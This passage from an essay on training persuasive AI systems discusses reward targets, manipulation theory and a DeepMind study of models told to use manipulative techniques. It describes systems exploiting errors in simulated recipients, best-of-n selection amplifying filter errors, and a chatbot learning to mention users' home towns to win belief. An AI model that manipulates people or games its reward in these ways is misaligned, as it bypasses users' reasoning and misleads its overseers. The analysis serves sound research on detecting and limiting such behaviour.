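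Some good messages will fail however precise the measurements are. Someone who hears that a treatment she has paid for doesn't work may be better informed and still wish nobody had told her. A minimum approval score would block that message, but lowering the minimum would let more flattery through. The developer has to decide which mistake is worse and what the system should do when no draft passes. Sending a plain summary of the evidence, or admitting that it has no good answer, would usually be safer than sending the draft that came closest to passing.

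### Shared errors and tests on real people

Five thresholds protect better than one only if they make different errors. If each let through 20% of bad messages, about one bad message in 3,000 would pass all five if their errors were independent, but 20% would pass if they all made the same errors.

Errors in the different scores are likely to overlap a lot. The same answer key may determine which beliefs are accurate, what probability a forecast should have, which answers on a transfer test are right and which counterarguments are sound, so one false entry could corrupt four of the scores. A single simulated recipient may also supply all five. If it readily accepts bare assertions, a confident message could raise its score on facts, keep its belief steady against a rebuttal and win its approval. Liu and colleagues found that their recipient model's answers to three questions about its openness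 were strongly correlated, so the answers gave them less information than three independent measures would have.

Using different simulations for different targets and having different people write the questions would both help. A developer could also routinely test simulations with Moore and colleagues' repeated sentence, and reject any in which it persuades the simulated people. But language models are trained on much the same text, so they may share faults that nobody has thought to test for.

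The remaining safeguard is a held-out test on real people, with questions not used in training. A developer could randomly assign participants to versions of the system that choose among 1, 4, 12 or 20 drafts, and measure all five targets, taking some measurements weeks later. If the simulated scores keep rising with the number of drafts while people's scores level off or fall, the system is exploiting errors in the simulation. The test requires hundreds or thousands of participants, but far fewer than training on people would.

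The test has to stay out of training, including the choice of which system to release. A developer who tests 12 systems and releases the best one is making the same kind of selection as a system that chooses among 12 drafts. If measurement error varies as much as the systems' true quality does, half of the best system's apparent lead over the average is luck. That system needs to be tested again, with new participants and new questions, before anyone relies on its score.

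## Whether a better target answers the objection to messages chosen for their effect

Suppose a health service trains a chatbot to leave people with accurate beliefs about vaccines. A man from Hull doubts its claim that a severe allergic reaction follows about one dose in a million. The claim is true and well supported. During training, people accepted such claims more often when a reply mentioned their home town, so the chatbot begins its next message with "As someone from Hull, you may have wondered about this" and repeats the figure. This time he believes it, although his home town has no bearing on the risk.

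Everything he read was true, and his beliefs are now more accurate. According to the process objection, the system still treated him wrongly. The argument has three premises:

1. A message is illegitimate if someone chose it for its effect on the recipient and not for the reasons it gives.
2. Training on any outcome in the recipient chooses messages for their effect.
3. Each of the new targets is an outcome in the recipient.

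If all three are true, replacing attitude change with a better target only changes which effect the system selects for, and its messages remain illegitimate.

The argument is incomplete. Under the first premise, a message is objectionable only if someone chose it for its effect and the reasons it gives played no part in the choice. The second premise covers only the first of these conditions. A critic also has to show that training selects messages without regard to the reasons they give, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

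### Teachers also choose what works

A teacher explains fractions by drawing pies, notices that half the class is lost, and switches to a number line because more pupils follow it. Nobody would object that she chose the explanation for its effect.

A critic can reply that the effect a teacher wants is for her pupils to see why an answer is right, and that a number line works by showing them why. Suppose she discovered that pupils believe whatever she says about fractions when she wears a red scarf. If she relied on the scarf, they would end up with true beliefs about fractions, but she would no longer be teaching them.

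The philosopher Klenk's definition of manipulation, in *(Online) Manipulation*, separates the number line and scarf examples. He says a person manipulates you if he aims to make you do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to you any reasons you have for it. This is true even if he cares a great deal about whether you have good reasons. The health service is in this position, since it cares that the claim about allergic reactions is true but lets the system use whatever gets people to believe it.

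Other examples are harder for the critic because they don't seem wrong. A passenger who yells to warn a driver chooses the yell for its effect. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), adds graphic pictures of what smoking does, which may give smokers no new information, and dressing up for a job interview, which reveals little about what someone is like on an ordinary day. Klenk is willing to count much everyday influence as manipulation, including what parents do with young children, and to say that it is often permissible.

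So the first premise is too strong. It is more defensible to say that choosing a message for its effect needs a justification, whatever reasons the message gives. Noggle describes two ways to understand this. Manipulation might always count against an action but sometimes be outweighed, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Or it might be wrong only by presumption, so that in some settings, such as a feint in football, it doesn't count against the action at all. On either view, a better target can supply part of the justification but doesn't remove the need for one. The health service also has less of an excuse than the passenger, because a chatbot has time to explain.

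### When only good reasons can earn the reward

The second premise looks weaker if a message can earn the reward only by giving good reasons. Choosing messages by their reward would then be a way of choosing good reasons, much as the teacher does.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes the things that are selected from the property they are selected for. He describes a toy in which balls fall through layers of holes that get smaller toward the bottom. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. In the same way, a system trained on accurate belief may mostly send messages that contain good reasons, because good reasons often lead people to the truth. It would still select those messages for changing beliefs, so it will also use the name of a town when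 that has the same effect.

A developer can test whether the reasons are doing the work. Suppose the health service randomly assigns volunteers to four kinds of reply. Some hear the true figure of one severe reaction in a million doses, and others hear a false one, one in a hundred. The "evidence" is the same honest summary of the safety data in every case, and everyone who heard the false figure gets a correction afterwards. The results might look like this:

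| Reply | Accept the true figure (%) | Accept the false figure (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Figure and evidence | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Figure and home town | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| All three | 75 | 35 | 40 |

The evidence helps people accept the true figure and reject the false one, while mentioning the home town makes them 15 points more likely to accept either. A reward for accurate belief would normally be based only on the true figure, so it favors the reply that includes everything. If the reward were instead based on the difference between acceptance of the true figure and acceptance of the false one, mentioning the home town would earn nothing, and even a small penalty for content that doesn't increase the difference would be enough to remove it from the reply.

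This reward is still based on the system's effect on recipients, but the system can earn it only by helping them tell true claims from false ones, which is difficult without giving them reasons. However, it could instead teach people to rely on a surface feature that the true figures share, as with selective robustness.

A system can also mislead people with good reasons by leaving others out, as one-sided teaching does. Noggle notes that even purely informational nudges might manipulate people this way. The reward therefore has to depend on the reasons the system leaves out as well as those it includes.

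Klenk suggests testing cases like these by asking whether the persuader would have chosen the same message if it had revealed no reasons. For the reply that mentions Hull, the answer is yes. If a reward could be earned only through good reasons, the answer would be no, and the second premise would no longer support the conclusion. In practice, none of the five targets meets that condition, so the objection to this premise succeeds in principle but doesn't help a developer much today.

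### Targets that examine how a belief came about

Two of the five targets partly measure process as well as outcome, although under the third premise all five are ordinary outcomes. Someone who passes a transfer test must have grasped something about why the claim is true, and someone who approves after full disclosure has considered how the system chose its words.

A critic can reply that a transfer test shows which reasons a person has at the end, but not whether those reasons convinced him. A frightening story about a sick child might persuade a man that a vaccine is worth having, and he might then read the statistics to reassure himself and pass the test. His approval also comes after the system has influenced him, so it doesn't show that he permitted the influence, just as a person can forgive someone for reading her diary without having allowed it.

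This reply is right within limits, but it requires more certainty than people usually do. An examiner can't observe a student's reasoning either, and infers it from answers that would be hard to produce without it. If few people can pass a transfer test without having received good reasons, a system trained on the test will mostly give good reasons. The third premise therefore holds to varying degrees. It holds completely for accurate belief and calibration, which depend only on the recipient's final credence. Calibration can even reward a system for overstating its case to a doubtful listener. The premise also holds for plain robustness to counterargument, and is weakest for understanding and disclosed approval.

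### The home-town message under each target

The man from Hull shows what these differences amount to.

If the training target is accurate belief, the system is rewarded because he now accepts a true claim. A calibration target also rewards it if his credence ends up matching the evidence. If mentioning Hull made him overconfident, a system trained on calibration would learn to mention home towns only to people who start out too doubtful, which is arguably more manipulative than mentioning them to everyone.

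A target of understanding neither rewards nor penalizes the mention of where he lives by itself. An evaluator might ask how many severe reactions to expect if a city of 250,000 people had two doses each. The answer is 0.5 on average, so most likely none, and the mention doesn't help him work this out. But it could help indirectly, by getting him to read an explanation he would otherwise have skipped. A teacher who learns her pupils' names may similarly get them to pay attention, though they still learn the material from her explanation.

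The robustness of his new belief depends on why he holds it. If he believes the figure because the chatbot seemed to know people like him, an opponent who also mentions Hull may win him back. If he feels loyal to the chatbot, he may ignore every opponent, including one with a sound objection. Only the selective version of the target, which rewards the system when he yields to sound objections, would penalize it for this.

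Approval without disclosure probably rewards the message, since people tend to like a personal touch. With disclosure, the evaluator tells him that the chatbot mentioned Hull because people believe it more often when it mentions their home town. He might then want to keep the belief and still mind how he came by it, as Christman's piano player did with his lessons. Approval with disclosure is the only one of the five targets that can directly penalize the home-town message, but it does so only if he objects, and many people would not.

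### Is the home-town message manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Apart from Klenk's account, three well-known options are Moti Gorin's view that it fails to track reasons, the idea that it bypasses reason, and Noggle's idea that it is a kind of trickery. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a test specifically for AI. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and time to think), and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse. Their verdicts on the home-town message differ:

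| Account | A message manipulates if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Klenk | its sender doesn't care whether it reveals reasons | Manipulative |
| Gorin | its sender deliberately uses influence that doesn't track reasons | Manipulative once the developer knows |
| Bypassing reason | it avoids the recipient's conscious reasoning | Unclear |
| Noggle's trickery account | its sender tries to induce a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Depends on the sender's aim |
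| Tarsney | it leads the recipient away from choices he would endorse | Not manipulative |

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses a very similar case. Some tools automatically test two versions of a web page and install whichever sells more, which may be the one that makes a subscription tiresome to cancel. The site's owner never meant to trick anybody, but Klenk still considers this manipulation because the owner was indifferent to how the winning design worked. The best-of-12 procedure is the same kind of tool, applied to sentences instead of web pages. Klenk accepts that his account might class everything generative AI writes as manipulative, which would make it useless for telling acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

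On Gorin's account, a failure to track reasons is manipulative only if it is deliberate. Nobody at the health service decided to mention Hull. But if the developer sees results like those in the four-reply test and leaves the home towns in, the failure becomes deliberate. Gorin also thinks that manipulation can leave a person's reasoning intact. One of his examples is a candidate who quotes the Bible so that religious voters will think he is like them, which works only because they draw an inference from what he says.

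This is why asking whether the message bypassed reason doesn't clearly settle the case. A subliminal advertisement, if such things worked, would bypass reason completely, but the man from Hull read the words and may have reasonably thought that the chatbot was paying attention to him. Some philosophers say instead that manipulation is hidden influence. The man could see the mention of Hull but not why it was there. Klenk asks what exactly has to be hidden, and points out that if how a message was generated counts, all unlabeled AI-written text would be manipulation. He also gives counterexamples from ordinary life. In one, taken from Gorin, a man encourages a recovering alcoholic colleague to drink so that she will lose a promotion to him. This is manipulation even though he hides nothing.

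*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account of manipulation. The man's belief about the vaccine is true, so the chatbot has not tricked him about that. But he may trust it more than he should because it sounds local, and misplaced trust is a faulty attitude. Supporters of the trickery account disagree about who decides what is faulty. If the attitude must be faulty in the sender's own eyes, a developer who never noticed the pattern is innocent, but under an objective standard the message looks like manipulation whether or not anyone noticed.

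The message passes Tarsney's test because the man would believe the same figure if he had read the safety data at leisure. A system that reliably moved people toward accurate beliefs would usually pass, so anyone who accepts this test has good reason to think a better target answers most of the objection. Massimo Renzo, whose account Noggle also describes, thinks people can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Tarsney's test leaves out the second failing. If the man gets vaccinated because a chatbot seemed friendly about Hull, he has done the right thing for the wrong reason.

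The choice between these views matters most when the developer makes a mistake. If the health service's figure had been wrong, mentioning the home town would have done just as much to make people believe it, but an honest account of the evidence would have given some of them a chance to notice the error.

### Nudging people toward the truth

Supporters of the health service could accept that the message is a nudge and still defend it. Neil Levy has argued that many nudges give people reasons. A default option works partly as a recommendation, and it is sensible to give a recommendation some weight. He has also defended "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to evidence. If the mention of Hull merely got the man to stop dismissing the safety data, it would be a nudge to reason. In the four-reply test, it would then have helped people only when the evidence was present, and would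 have made them better at rejecting the false figure.

Levy's defense also covers cues about whether a speaker is trustworthy, but mentioning the listener's home town is more suspect as a cue of this kind. Suppose trustworthy sources mention a listener's town 30% of the time and untrustworthy ones 10% of the time. Hearing his town mentioned should triple the listener's odds that the source is trustworthy, so if he started at 50%, he should move to 75%. But once every trained chatbot mentions people's towns, trustworthy and untrustworthy sources do it equally often, and he should stay at 50%. Until he realizes this, he is responding sensibly to a cue that training has made uninformative.

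Thomas Grundmann goes further than most in arguing that nudging can give people knowledge, even though it steers them without offering reasons. The man's belief might count as knowledge if the health service used home towns only to promote true claims, since he would then be following a reliable guide. His knowledge would depend entirely on the health service keeping to that policy, which he cannot check.

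Evan Riley worries less about individual nudges than about programs of nudging. He accepts that some nudges are permissible, and even called for, but doubts that approving them one at a time can justify a whole program, because a program risks epistemic injustice, or wronging people as thinkers. People who are constantly nudged in ways that bypass their reflection may get less practice at reflecting. This worry applies especially to training, which can only produce a program, since the same system talks to many people and nobody reviews each message.

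Defenders of nudging often reply that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a chatbot has to begin its reply somehow. Noggle answers that a man on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, objects that many choices come out about the same however someone frames them, and that an unplanned frame differs from a designed one. He compares unplanned frames to the many old cities that grew street by street, and sees little gain in calling the result urban planning. A developer who accepts this can pick among harmless openings at random. The reply will still affect the reader, but nobody will have chosen its opening for that effect.

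### Who chose the target, and who agreed to it

Epistemic paternalism is interfering with people's inquiries, without consulting them, to improve their own beliefs. Judges do it when they keep a defendant's past convictions from a jury that might give them too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gives the fullest defense of the practice in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), where he argues that it is justified if two conditions hold. The reasons to improve people's beliefs must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and the available evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will end up better informed.

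Training on an average can easily violate the second condition. Suppose a message reduces squared error by 0.09 for 900 people and increases it by 0.25 for another 100. The average improvement is 0.056, so training favors the message, although it makes one person in ten's beliefs less accurate. To satisfy Ahlstrom-Vij, a developer would have to look for groups that a message harms and stop sending it to them, or reject any message that harms a sizeable group.

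The jury case also has safeguards that most persuasive AI lacks. The rules of evidence are public, both sides can argue about how a judge applies them, and a higher court can overturn the judge's decision. There are no such checks on a company that privately picks accurate belief as its target and writes its own answer key. The company may also have a motive to leave questions out of the key. If a vaccine's manufacturer ran the chatbot, the man from Hull could reasonably worry that the key covered allergic reactions but not whether the vaccine worked.

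His position would be different if he had set up the chatbot himself. Suppose he knows that he dismisses medical statistics too quickly, and asks it to challenge him in whatever way works. He has then chosen the target and agreed to messages being selected for their effect, so this no longer happens without his knowledge. Klenk leaves open whether consent can make manipulation acceptable, and mentions users who might willingly adopt a health assistant that relies on manipulation.

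Consent to a goal doesn't automatically extend to every way of reaching it. The man may have expected blunt arguments, and neither he nor the developer could have known in advance that training would teach the system to mention home towns. A developer can partly fix this by looking for patterns in the messages that earn the most reward, describing them in plain language and letting users switch them off. Most people can understand a description like "People trust this assistant more when it mentions where they live." Agreeing to the methods in this way answers the process objection more directly than any change of target, but only for people who choose the system. Someone who meets a chatbot on a website has usually agreed only to the terms of service.

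### Restricting the means

The alternative is to limit how a system may persuade, as well as what it aims to achieve. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who says in the *Rhetoric* (1355b) that the task of rhetoric is to find the available means of persuasion in each case, rather than to succeed at persuading. He compares it to medicine, where a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover.

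A target based on this view would assess a reply before anyone reacted to it. Graders could score how relevant, accurate and complete its reasons are, and the system would earn the same reward whether or not the man from Hull changed his mind. The second premise would then no longer hold for him, but it would still hold for the graders, because a system trained on their scores is choosing messages for their effect on them. When graders can't check the facts, such training can favor replies that merely sound right.

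Aristotle's definition doesn't say which of the available means are fair, either. Early in the *Rhetoric*, he criticizes speakers who stir up a jury's anger or pity, which he compares to bending a ruler before using it. But he later counts the speaker's character and the audience's emotions as means of persuasion alongside argument, and mentioning Hull would be a clumsy attempt to use the speaker's character. He adds that a sophist is defined by his purpose, not his skill. Aristotle therefore doesn't give developers a list of permitted techniques, and they have to write their own.

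Koralus wants to change the form of the conversation. He describes nudging by AI as "digital rhetoric" that could shape what millions of people think without their noticing. He proposes systems modeled on Socrates, which would ask questions that prompt people to think and leave the conclusion open. A Socratic chatbot would ask the man from Hull what he has heard about allergic reactions and what evidence would change his mind. It might then show him how researchers count reactions and let him decide what to make of it.

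Asking questions does not guarantee openness, however. Liu, Shen and colleagues' persuader also learned to open with questions, even though all its rewards were for persuading. Socrates himself often asks questions that allow only one sensible answer. Koralus's proposal differs from ordinary persuasion in that the system has no conclusion to promote. A rule about the form of its messages can't ensure this, so the developer also has to remove any reward that depends on which conclusion the user reaches.

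### Google DeepMind's study of manipulative techniques

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how much persuasion a system would lose if its developer banned manipulative techniques. The study was designed to measure manipulation, though, not to test a ban. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, and they tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health.

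Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They then learned more about it in one of three ways:

- Some turned over information cards that favored one side.
- Others talked for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told this model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
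- The rest talked with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the petitions, charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

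Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of manipulative treatment from the harm of its results. To measure the first, they had a language model search the replies for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They searched only the replies about public policy, because they had checked the language model's ratings against human judgments only on that subject. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without them.

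More than three times as much manipulation had surprisingly little effect on the results:

| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Manipulation instructions compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models had more effect on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both models had more effect on three of four measures | Strengthened existing views more often |
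| Health | Mixed, and in one case worse than the cards | Reversed people's views more often |

People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which alone would make guilt look ineffective.

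This is cautiously good news for developers, because if most manipulative techniques add little, banning them would not make a system much less persuasive. On policy questions, at least, a system without instructions to manipulate did about as well as one with them. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equal. In finance and health, where the instructions did make some difference, nobody counted the techniques. The researchers also instructed the model rather than training it to persuade. Training would probably lead a model to use the few techniques that work, and the correlations suggest that maligning people could be one of them.

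The 8.8% figure probably understates how often participants encountered manipulation, because both models concealed their goals. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which supplied the list of techniques, holds that deception and a lack of transparency always bypass rational decision-making. By that standard, all the AI conversations involved some manipulation, even those without guilt, fear or false urgency.

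### What a ban can catch

The home-town message would pass all eight checks. It contains no threat or false promise, and the sentence about Hull could appear in an ordinary conversation. Klenk doubts that software can identify manipulation from the text alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair complaint, depending on why the speaker says it.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft can magnify the errors of any filter, as it can those of a reward model. If 4% of the drafts that pass the filter are still manipulative, and these always score highest, the best of 12 will be manipulative about 39% of the time. If manipulative drafts score no better than the others, the chance stays at 4%. A ban and a better target therefore work best together, because the target gives manipulation no advantage and the ban removes at least the crude shortcuts. EU law already combines the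 two in a way. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so the home-town message would almost certainly be legal.

A developer can also restrict what the system knows about the recipient. Graders who know the topic but nothing about the recipient could help select the reasons first, and the system would then choose only the wording of those reasons that readers understand best. A system that never receives the man's home town can't exploit it, but knowing less about him also limits how usefully it can adapt to him, and good teaching depends on knowing what a pupil already believes. A reasonable compromise is to tell the system what he has said about vaccines but not where he lives.
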